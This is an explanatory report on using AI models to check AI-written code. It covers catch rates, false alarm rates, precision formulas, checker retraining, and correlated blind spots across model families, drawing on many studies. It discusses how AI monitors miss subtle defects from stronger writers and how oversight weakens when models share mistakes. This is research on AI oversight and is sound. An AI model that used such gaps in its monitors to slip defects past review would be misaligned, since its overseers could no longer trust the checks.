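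On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, where 40% to 50% of attempts succeeded, checking improved almost linearly with the ability to solve problems. On hard problems, where 20% to 30% of attempts succeeded, it soon levelled off. Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored about 0.7 as checkers. Checkers often work out their own answer and compare it with the writer's, which fails when their own answer is wrong. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of them, but their checking scores still differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem was evidently not enough to notice a subtle error in someone else's solution.

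The researchers also measured how much each checker raised the share of correct answers, comparing the share before checking with the share among accepted answers. GPT-4o usually helped more than Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference shrank when problems were very easy or very hard, and when the writer was strong. Both checkers recognised correct answers on easy problems, where there was little left to improve, and neither judged well on hard ones. With strong writers, both missed most of the errors that GPT-4o would have caught from a weaker writer, and neither raised the share of correct answers by more than about 10 percentage points.

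A company that uses a strong model to write code could conclude that the cheap checker is enough, since the expensive one does little better. It could also conclude that review by either model is worth little and spend the money on tests instead. Both conclusions need caution because the "strong" checker here was GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of 2026.

Checking helped most when the writer was fairly weak. On mathematics problems that 70% to 80% of attempts solved, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o checked their answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. On the same problems, Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its checker was right 95.4% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time, but the pair used 60% fewer GPT-4o tokens. These results favour having a cheap model write and an expensive one check, while most companies hope to do the opposite with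 code.

### How defects in code change as writers improve

OpenAI's budget study is the closest parallel in code to Zhou's result. As the reviewer's reasoning budget shrank, its catch rate fell faster on Codex's patches than on patches written by people. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. Their result supports Zhou's only indirectly, because they compared a model's code with people's, not a stronger model's with a weaker one's.

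Older research on the bugs themselves loosely fits the pattern. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews 126 studies and finds that low-level mistakes became less prominent between GPT-2 and GPT-4o, while errors of logic and meaning stood out more. According to the survey, researchers studied some models much more than others, which affects how many kinds of bug they found. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The share of tasks passed rose from 72% to 77%, and the share of bugs in the most severe category rose from 7% to 14%. The newer model did not necessarily produce a larger number of severe bugs, because their share can also rise when there are fewer minor ones.

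It is less clear whether models make different mistakes from people. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which OpenAI's early Codex model repeated common human mistakes, and another that lists ten bug patterns that differ from human ones. Comparisons are difficult partly because each programming language has its own tools and labels. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that a Python runtime error and a Java warning may come from the same kind of defect. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) covers 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models, but compilers and runtimes can report these without a checker.

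Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, found that models' mistakes were much less varied than people's. They ran wrong solutions to programming-contest problems from several models, including DeepSeek-V3, and from people, and recorded which tests each solution failed. Most pairs of model solutions had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means they failed exactly the same tests. A narrow range of mistakes is easier for a checker to learn, but a checker that can't recognise one of them will miss it repeatedly.

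### Patches that pass every test for the task

The most useful evidence on current writers comes from a benchmark of defects that the request did not mention. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a defect that was typically repaired 88 days later. They gave coding agents the original tasks and ran two sets of tests on the resulting code. One set checked the requested behaviour and whether existing features still worked, and the other checked for the defect that the original change had introduced.

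In one task, the agent had to change the order of two steps in a Python library, after which both steps would read the same fields. Users often supplied the fields as a generator, a Python object that can be read only once, so the second step found nothing. The fix takes one line, but none of the 11 models avoided the defect.

The published percentages imply the following counts for six of the models.

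| Writer | Failed the task's tests | Passed them but had the later defect | Passed both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 173 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85 | 91 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55 | 122 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47 | 113 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 140 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 17 | 151 | 44 |

Writers that were better at the stated task failed its tests less often, but most of the additional patches that passed still had the hidden defect. Among unsatisfactory patches, 13% of Qwen3.5-27B's passed all the tests for the task, compared with 71% of Opus 5's and 81% of Sol's. The failures that any test run would reveal disappeared first, much as the surface errors did in mathematics.

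The figures in the middle column would be far lower in ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues chose only tasks on which a previous developer had left such a defect. The models repeated many of these oversights, but this selection means the benchmark can't show that models make different mistakes from people. The Qwen models worked in a simpler harness than the Claude and GPT models, which may explain some of the differences in the table.

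The agents had the skill to avoid these defects. When Patel's team described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, the models succeeded 91% of the time on average. Like the weak checkers that recognised an omission once Guo and colleagues had named it, the agents mainly needed to know what to look for. They did worst on silent defects, which give a wrong result without an error message. On average, they solved the task and avoided the defect 12.5% of the time when it was silent and 18.5% of the time when it raised an error.

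Asking the agent to review and correct its own finished patch helped only partly. After the review, Opus 5 passed both sets of tests on 36% of tasks, up from 25%, but its pass rate on the original tests fell from 78% to 68%. Sol rose from 18% to 24% on both sets and fell from 84% to 70% on the original tests. So even a checker as strong as the writer left most of these defects in place and broke some working patches. The researchers did not test a weaker checker, which might have done worse or failed in the same places.

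### What checkers tend to overlook

A change in the kind of mistakes writers make matters only if the new kind is harder for checkers to find, and several studies suggest that it is. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten recent models search 20 open-source projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported variant, accounted for 18% of the maintainers' fixes but 8% of the models' findings. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, accounted for 10% of the fixes and 19% of the findings.

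All ten models reported a similar mix of problems. Stronger models and longer thinking found more of the maintainers' bugs, mainly by reporting more problems, but the neglected kinds did not make up a larger share of the reports. A smaller model with more thinking could also match a larger one at lower cost. GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest thinking setting found 17.3% of the maintainers' bugs for $131, while the larger Sol at a medium setting found 16.9% for $678.

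A panel of other models confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no fix. Maintainers probably hear more about missing cases because users run into them, which would explain part of the difference. The code dated from before 2025, so the result shows what checkers notice in general but provides little evidence about code written by frontier models.

Defects that one reviewer has missed also seem harder for the next to find. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the change was merged, but only 64% of those they had missed. A strong writer that tests and rereads its code before submitting it similarly removes the easy defects, leaving the harder ones for its checker.

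Current small and large models both have trouble with such patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on Django patches, 55 of which looked plausible but failed a stricter set of tests. The models accepted fewer of these wrong patches when they thought more, but at every setting they wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the stricter tests may require behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Opus, the only model tested for memory of the official fixes, accepted wrong patches more often on issues whose fix it could fully recall. Like Qwen2.5-72B with the primes, it failed to use what it knew to reject a plausible wrong answer.

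### The same checker with a better writer

The earlier example of 100 patches shows what a falling catch rate would mean. The first writer produced 30 defective patches, and the checker caught 70% of them. Suppose a better writer produces only 10 defective patches, and the same checker catches either 70% or 30% of them. The false alarm rate stays at 10%. All these rates are invented for illustration.

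| | First writer | Better writer, catch rate unchanged | Better writer, catch rate lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective patches | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Defects caught | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| Defects accepted | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| False alarms | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Defects among accepted patches | 12.5% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Reduction due to review | 17.5 points | 6.4 points | 2.0 points |

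In the last column, the checker accepts 88 patches, of which 7 (8.0%) are defective. Without review, 10% would have been defective, so the benefit of review has shrunk from 17.5 percentage points to 2. About 11 points of that fall come from the better writer leaving fewer defects to catch, and the other 4 or so come from the checker's lower catch rate. A company whose checker is becoming less useful therefore can't conclude that the writer's mistakes have become harder to see.

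Precision falls too, from 0.75 with the first writer to 0.25 in the last column, so three of every four alarms are false.

The better writer's patches are still safer, since they are defective less often before review (10%) than the first writer's are after it (12.5%). A company that cares about the quality of its software, rather than the performance of its checker, should welcome this, but its total number of defects may still rise. Accepted defects fall from nine to seven per 100 patches, yet a company that also submits 30% more patches, far less than the recent growth at Anthropic, ends up with slightly more defects. The remaining defects may also take longer to discover, because writers learn to avoid those that cause an immediate failure.

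### Retraining the checker

Supporters of small specialised checkers also reply that a checker can be updated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with three models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, trained to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. On mathematics questions, the weaker writers solved about 17% to 26%, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. Every checker trained on the weaker writers' answers did worse on the stronger writers' answers.

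Training on the stronger writers' answers instead improved accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 points. Training the checker to prefer good judgements to bad ones helped much more than teaching it only to imitate good judgements, which barely helped. The new checkers were almost as accurate as the old ones on the older writers' answers, and sometimes more accurate. For two of the three models, further training an existing checker on new answers worked about as well as starting again. The study supports regular retraining, but it used mathematics and general knowledge questions, and choosing between two answers is easier than judging one patch. The study shares many authors with Zhou's team, so independent groups still need to test both halves of the argument.

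Singh and colleagues could collect the new writers' mistakes immediately because they knew the answers to all the questions. With code, a team usually has to wait for someone to find the defects. The median wait in Patel's collection was 88 days, so a team that changes its writer every quarter would be training its checker on mistakes from a model it was about to replace.

Planted bugs are quicker to produce, but they may not resemble the writer's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker should be measured on errors from the writer it will review, since it can excel at finding random errors and still miss most of that writer's. A company could collect these errors faster by adapting Patel's method. It would give each new writer a few hundred old tasks from its own repositories, run the tests that engineers added when they later repaired defects,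 and keep the patches that fail. Within days it would have labelled mistakes from the new writer, and it could use some to retrain the checker and others to measure its catch rate. The collection would still leave out any mistake that the company's engineers had never made or never noticed.

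## Whether a weak checker can recognise correct code

Testing a checker only on the writer's mistakes can measure its catch rate but not its false alarm rate, because the test includes no correct patches. Most of a good writer's patches are correct, so a useful checker must also recognise correct code. Many weak checkers are far worse at this than at finding bugs, and so are some strong ones.

### A repaired function and a harmless one

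Fort reported that eight cheap models had all found the FreeBSD flaw. A reader then gave the repaired function to one of them, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort followed up by showing six models the flawed and repaired versions three times each. The repair adds a check that the incoming data will fit, so a model should call the repaired version safe.

Fort had also tried more than 25 models on a short Java program that appears to have an injection flaw, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command. The program makes a list containing "safe", the user's text and "moresafe", in that order. It deletes the first item, then puts the item at position 1 into the command. Java counts positions from 0, so position 1 now holds "moresafe", and the user's text never reaches the database.

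| Checker | Flawed function: flaw found | Repaired function: cleared | Harmless Java: cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | no |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The models that wrongly rejected the repaired function usually did so on the grounds that an attacker could send a negative length, which would get past a check that rejects lengths above 96. But FreeBSD stores this length as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. Even if it were signed, C would convert it to unsigned before the comparison, turning −1 into 4,294,967,295, which the check would reject. The models flagged a problem that does occur in other programs, without confirming that it applied here. The length's type is declared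 in a separate file, which the models had no tools to look up. A harness with such tools might have prevented some of these false alarms.

On the Java code, GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest model in the table, was right where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 were wrong. But small models such as Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 nano also failed, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every time, so Fort overstates the pattern in describing the results as close to the reverse of what size would predict. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 passes it. The code also comes from a well-known public benchmark, so some models may have seen it in training. Still, GPT-OSS-120b called the harmless Java a critical flaw even though it was the only model to clear the repaired function every time, so recognising one piece of safe code is evidently a poor predictor of recognising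 another.

A larger test on real vulnerabilities gave similar results. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Grok-4, on 114 vulnerable pieces of code and their repaired versions. The published counts imply that 52.5% of the verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly a third of the correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. When given no hint about the type of flaw, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but identified the actual flaw less than 10% of the time. Most of its correct flags were therefore luck, and an engineer who followed its explanations would usually have repaired the wrong thing.

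### Comparing correct code with a written request

A checker can usually compare a patch with the original request, which ought to make correct code easier to recognise. Jin and Chen (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, using correct solutions to more than 700 short Python tasks. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each task's description and solution, and asked whether the code did what the description required.

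On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no. It accepted 22% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11% when it also had to correct any program it rejected. Claude's acceptance rate fell less, from 78% to 67%. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for a correction leads a model to assume that something is wrong. GPT-4o accepted 85% when asked to describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and then compare the two. But this improvement could have come from leniency instead of better judgement, because every solution in the study was correct and a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

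Jin and Chen (2026) addressed this in a follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which added a buggy version of each program and tested five models. On the MBPP benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 184 of about 510 correct programs. When it was also asked to explain and correct its rejections, it rejected 451, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. That is at least 14 additional false alarms for each additional bug caught. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 75% of the correct MBPP programs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, still rejected 59%.

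Jin and Chen classified the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Some of these rejections may be defensible, since a short description can allow behaviour that the official solution doesn't have.

Newer models vary much more. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models correct and buggy versions of 114 small circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. Most of the bugs were real mistakes made by other models. Together, the 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model, rejected only 2 of the 114 correct designs, while the older and larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13 and GPT-5.4 rejected 33. A weak checker can therefore recognise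 correct code, at least when the code is short and has a full specification. Most of the designs came from a public benchmark, which may have helped models that had seen it in training.

Mahmud also found that asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, raised the accuracy of three models that answer briefly by 8 points on average. Adding an instruction to trace the circuit step by step brought the total gain to between 11 and 16 points, but the same instruction did not help when the verdict came first. In 15 reviews, a model gave its verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. The order of verdict and explanation may explain part of Jin and Chen's result, because their original prompts asked for the verdict first, while the comparison that helped GPT-4o put it last.

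How often a checker rejects correct code also depends on its instructions and harness. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, the three Claude 5.5 models could run code and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. Across all settings, they rejected correct Django patches in 27 of 315 reviews (8.6%) and wrong ones in 205 of 495 (41%). The models that classified the 27 false alarms judged that most concerned behaviour the official fix shares, so some may reflect real weaknesses.

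### Why rare defects make false alarms matter more

A checker's precision depends on its catch rate c, its false alarm rate f and the share d of patches that are defective:

precision = cd / (cd + f(1 − d))

The checker from the earlier example, with c = 0.70 and f = 0.10, has a precision of 75% when 30% of patches are defective but only 27% when 5% are. Another way to write the formula shows why:

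correct alarms per false alarm = (c / f) × (d / (1 − d))

The checker's ratio c/f is 7 in both cases, but the writer's ratio d/(1 − d) falls from 0.43 to 0.05. As a result, the checker raises three correct alarms for every false one with the first writer, but only about one correct alarm for every three false ones with the second.

A better catch rate can't make up for this. Even if the checker caught every defect from the better writer, its precision would be only 34%. To get back to 75% with the same catch rate, it would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.2%. As writers improve, a checker has to become much better at recognising correct code to keep its warnings as accurate as before, even if the remaining bugs are no harder to find. Running tests before the review has the same effect, because the tests remove some of the defective patches.

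Applying the formula to Mahmud's results shows how much the false alarm rate matters. The last column shows the result if only 5% of designs were defective and each checker's rates stayed the same.

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision if 5% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 11.4% | 31% |
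| GPT-OSS-120b | 98.2% | 14.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 8% |

Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 caught the same number of bugs. If 50 of 1,000 designs were defective, each model would correctly flag about 48 of them, but Haiku would also flag about 17 correct designs and GPT-5.4 about 275. Haiku's false-alarm estimate is rough because it is based on only two false alarms.

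Stricter tests rejected 16.7% of all the agent-written patches that had passed the benchmark's original tests, which provides an estimate of the real defect rate for the Django patches. At that rate, the Claude 5.5 models' combined results imply a precision of about 49%, despite their fairly low false alarm rate.

### When a comment is worth making

Low precision is tolerable if each real bug is expensive and false alarms are quick to dismiss. Trębacz and colleagues express this as a formula for the value of one review comment:

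P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment identifies a real problem, and C_saved is what the team saves by learning of it now. C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, which the team incurs whether or not the comment is right. C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong comment, such as an unnecessary change to working code.

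Suppose that finding a bug now saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 10 minutes. A comment with a 75% chance of being right is then worth 45 − 5 − 2.5 = 37.5 minutes on average. One with a 27% chance is worth 16.2 − 5 − 7.3 = 3.9 minutes, so it is barely worth making. If the bug is minor and finding it saves only 15 minutes, the same two comments are worth 3.75 and −8.25 minutes.

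Setting the formula to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

(C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

The minimum probability at which a suspected bug is worth reporting is 21% for the 60-minute bug and 60% for the minor one. For a security flaw that would take 100 hours to deal with later, it is about 0.25%. A company could therefore reasonably let a checker report doubtful security flaws while requiring it to be fairly sure about small bugs.

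To apply the rule, the checker needs a realistic estimate of its chance of being right, and many weak checkers can't produce one. In Mahmud's test, the models with the shortest answers (under 100 tokens) rated their verdicts as almost certain, but got about 17% to 33% of them wrong. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, rated 224 of its 228 verdicts as fully certain, but 48 of the 228 were wrong. Models that reasoned at length gave much more accurate estimates.

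The formula also treats each comment separately, but the harm from false alarms accumulates. An engineer who has dismissed ten wrong comments may not read the eleventh, even if it is right.

### Quiet reviewers and noisy ones

OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate to make its reviewer more precise. Trębacz and colleagues argue that engineers will bypass a noisy check, even if it is good in principle. SWE-check's developers came to favour precision for a similar reason.

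The trade-off arises because many of a checker's findings are uncertain. Reporting only the findings with the highest confidence removes false alarms but also some real bugs. In 1,000 patches with 50 defects, the checker from the earlier example catches 35 and raises 95 false alarms. A stricter setting might catch 20 and raise 19 false alarms (invented figures). Precision would rise from 27% to 51%, but the checker would miss 30 defects instead of 15.

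A precise code reviewer can still be of little use if it misses most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewers on 174 past changes to Python projects, each with one known defect. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, made mostly useful comments (78%) but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third. Among these, GPT-5 mini found 33.7% and the larger GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, but GPT-5 mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower.

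There is less evidence on how engineers react to noise. Pereira and colleagues say that engineers using review agents found that noisy comments reduced their productivity and gave them a reason to delay adoption, but they give no figures. The best-documented case is curl, an open-source program for transferring data, which used to pay people who reported security flaws. LWN, an open-source software news site, reports that the project ended these payments in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. The project had asked people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts.

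Curl's reporters could hope for a reward and lost little by being wrong, while the maintainers had to check the reports. A company that runs its own checker also has to check what it reports, so it has more reason to limit false alarms. But accurate reports can overwhelm people too. Stenberg, who leads curl, says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every report in recent months had involved AI. The maintainers were still overloaded. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the project announced that people should post reports of low and medium severity publicly, where anyone could help assess them. Over 90% of reports in the last few years had been below high severity. In terms of OpenAI's formula, P(correct) had risen, but C_saved was often small and C_verification was still high.

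### Filtering, abstaining and proving

A company can have a second model filter the checker's alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose the filter dismisses 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones. If the checker raised 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, about 32 correct and 19 false would remain, raising precision from 27% to 62%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested such filters on warnings from static analysis of a company's code. The best correctly classified 93% to 94% of the warnings, and the models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check one from about 10 minutes to 3. But a filter that dismissed every warning would also be accurate if most were false, so accuracy alone can overstate a filter's usefulness.

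Models can also improve their own reviews. When Pereira and colleagues had each model criticise and revise its comments, it found more of the known defects, and a larger share of its comments were useful. Repeating the review is less effective. Mahmud had each of three models judge every design five times and took the majority verdict, but all five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, and accuracy didn't improve. In Fort's test, three of the six models wrongly rejected the repaired function in every run, so a majority vote across runs would have given the same wrong answer.

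Allowing a checker to abstain should help if it abstains mainly on code it would otherwise misjudge. Mahmud's prompt allowed abstention, but the published rates imply that at most one of the 2,736 main reviews ended without a verdict, even though some models were wrong about nearly a third of the designs. In the study by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed to reach a decision on almost half of the patches it investigated with tools. Permission to abstain evidently does not ensure that a checker abstains in the right cases, and a person still has to review the patches it leaves undecided.

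A stronger remedy is to require a demonstration of each finding. Jin and Chen's follow-up did this by running both the rejected program and the model's proposed correction. The filter reversed the rejection if the original passed the tests and the correction either failed them or passed and behaved the same way. If only the correction passed, the rejection stood. Averaged over the five models, the false alarm rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, though in most cases the models also accepted slightly more programs with bugs.

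These results are optimistic because the filter used the benchmarks' own tests, which a company reviewing a new patch wouldn't have. With only generated tests, the company would face the same problem as Guo and colleagues' cascade, which rejected about two thirds of correct patches.

Even a sound demonstration that code misbehaves doesn't establish that the fault is a vulnerability. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproducers (programs or instructions that trigger the reported behaviour). Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts: 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 was completely wrong. So 91% of the reports identified real problems, but only 11% identified vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability,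 which explains part of the difference.

A reproducer can show how a program behaves, but someone must still decide whether that behaviour is wrong and how much it matters. Stenberg notes that many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had ever encountered. The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

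## Whether a different model family makes up for a weaker checker

A checker that misses many defects could still be useful if it catches the ones that other checkers overlook. This is the argument for using a checker from a different model family (one developer's line of models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT) than the model that wrote the code. Models in a family are trained on much of the same data in much the same way, so even a strong checker from the same family may share the mistaken assumption that caused a defect, while a weaker model from another developer may not.

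### How often two checkers miss the same defect

Suppose two checkers review every patch, and a defect gets through only if both miss it. If the first misses a share m₁ of defects and the second a share m₂, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the rate at which two independent checkers would both miss a defect. The second depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to miss the same defects. If two checkers each miss 30% of defects, 9% get past both when the checkers are independent, 19.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 30% when it is 1, in which case the second checker adds nothing.

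The formula shows when a weaker checker from a different model family is the better choice. In this invented example, a company whose first checker misses 30% of defects is choosing a second.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 20% | 0.6 | 17.0% |
| Weaker, different family | 40% | 0.1 | 14.2% |
| Much weaker, different family | 70% | 0.1 | 23.1% |

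The different-family checker that misses 40% of defects beats the same-family checker that misses 20%, but the different-family checker that misses 70% does not. With these correlations, a different-family checker has to catch just over half of all defects to match that same-family checker. However different it is, a checker that catches 10% of defects can lower the joint miss rate by at most 10 percentage points, even if the first checker missed all of those defects.

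Adding a second, independent checker helps only if it rejects defective patches more often than correct ones. A coin toss is independent of every checker, but it rejects correct and defective patches at the same rate, so adding it wouldn't lower the share of defects among the accepted patches.

A second checker adds false alarms, even when both checkers are skilled. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct patches and the company acts on an alarm from either, it will wrongly reject 19% of correct patches when the false alarms are independent, but 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5. Checkers that catch different bugs will probably also raise different false alarms, so a company that mixes families needs some way to verify what they report.

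The correlation in the formula is between two checkers. Blind spots that a checker shares with the writer instead raise its miss rate on that writer's patches.

### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers had the same hope for software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This makes a system much more reliable if the versions fail on different inputs.

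*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the million. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

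Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line at both 0 and 180 degrees, and remembered only one of those angles. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, each common fault involved programs from both universities, so a different education had not prevented these faults.

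Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. Both explanations could apply to models from different companies, especially when the models review code that has already passed its tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 language models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-OSS-120B. The models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On an average problem, 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%.

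When three programs from the same model voted, they achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Drawing the three programs from a mixture of models raised this to 44%. Voting between programs from the strongest pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, gave a correct result 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

These results concern mistakes in writing code, and models may differ more when they review it. Voting is also a harder test of diversity than review, because at least two of the three programs must be right, whereas one checker is enough to catch a defect. Some of the shared failures also came from tests that were hard for every model. But such failures still matter to a company, because a defect that both checkers miss will get through even if they missed it only because it was hard.

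### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that models from different companies make increasingly similar mistakes as they improve. If so, adding a second frontier model from another company provides less variety than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had got wrong. It used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

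Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions, including those that only one model got wrong. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should agree on about 65.3% of them, almost always because both are right. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so that a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. Goel's team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its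 band, and found that the more accurate models were more similar.

The cause is unclear. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, accurate models may agree on the right one and appear to share a mistake. Hard questions could also produce agreement, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on them. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examines whether such measures add any information beyond the models' capability. It cites a 2003 comparison of older diversity measures that found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a group's diversity and its accuracy.

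Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Their stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while weak models from different companies often failed alike, for example by choosing the same slow algorithm. None of their models was at the frontier, so the failures of frontier models may still converge. But their study gives no reason to expect a weak checker's mistakes in code to be distinctive.

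Even if frontier models do converge, this gives only limited support for using weak checkers. Neither study measured the ρ in the joint-miss formula. They looked at which answer a model chose, while a checker misses a defect in only one way, by accepting the patch. A stronger checker can also be the better choice despite a higher correlation. If the first checker misses 30% of defects, and a strong checker from another family misses 20% with a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 15%. A weak checker from another family with a correlation of 0.1 would match this only if it missed no more than about 43% by itself.

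Both studies also tested models as judges, and these results are less favourable to weak checkers. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with another model's. This judge marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake, and marked right answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong itself. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A weak checker that compares a strong model's code with its own solution may reject correct code for the same reason, and a checker from a different family won't help if it can't solve the problem either.

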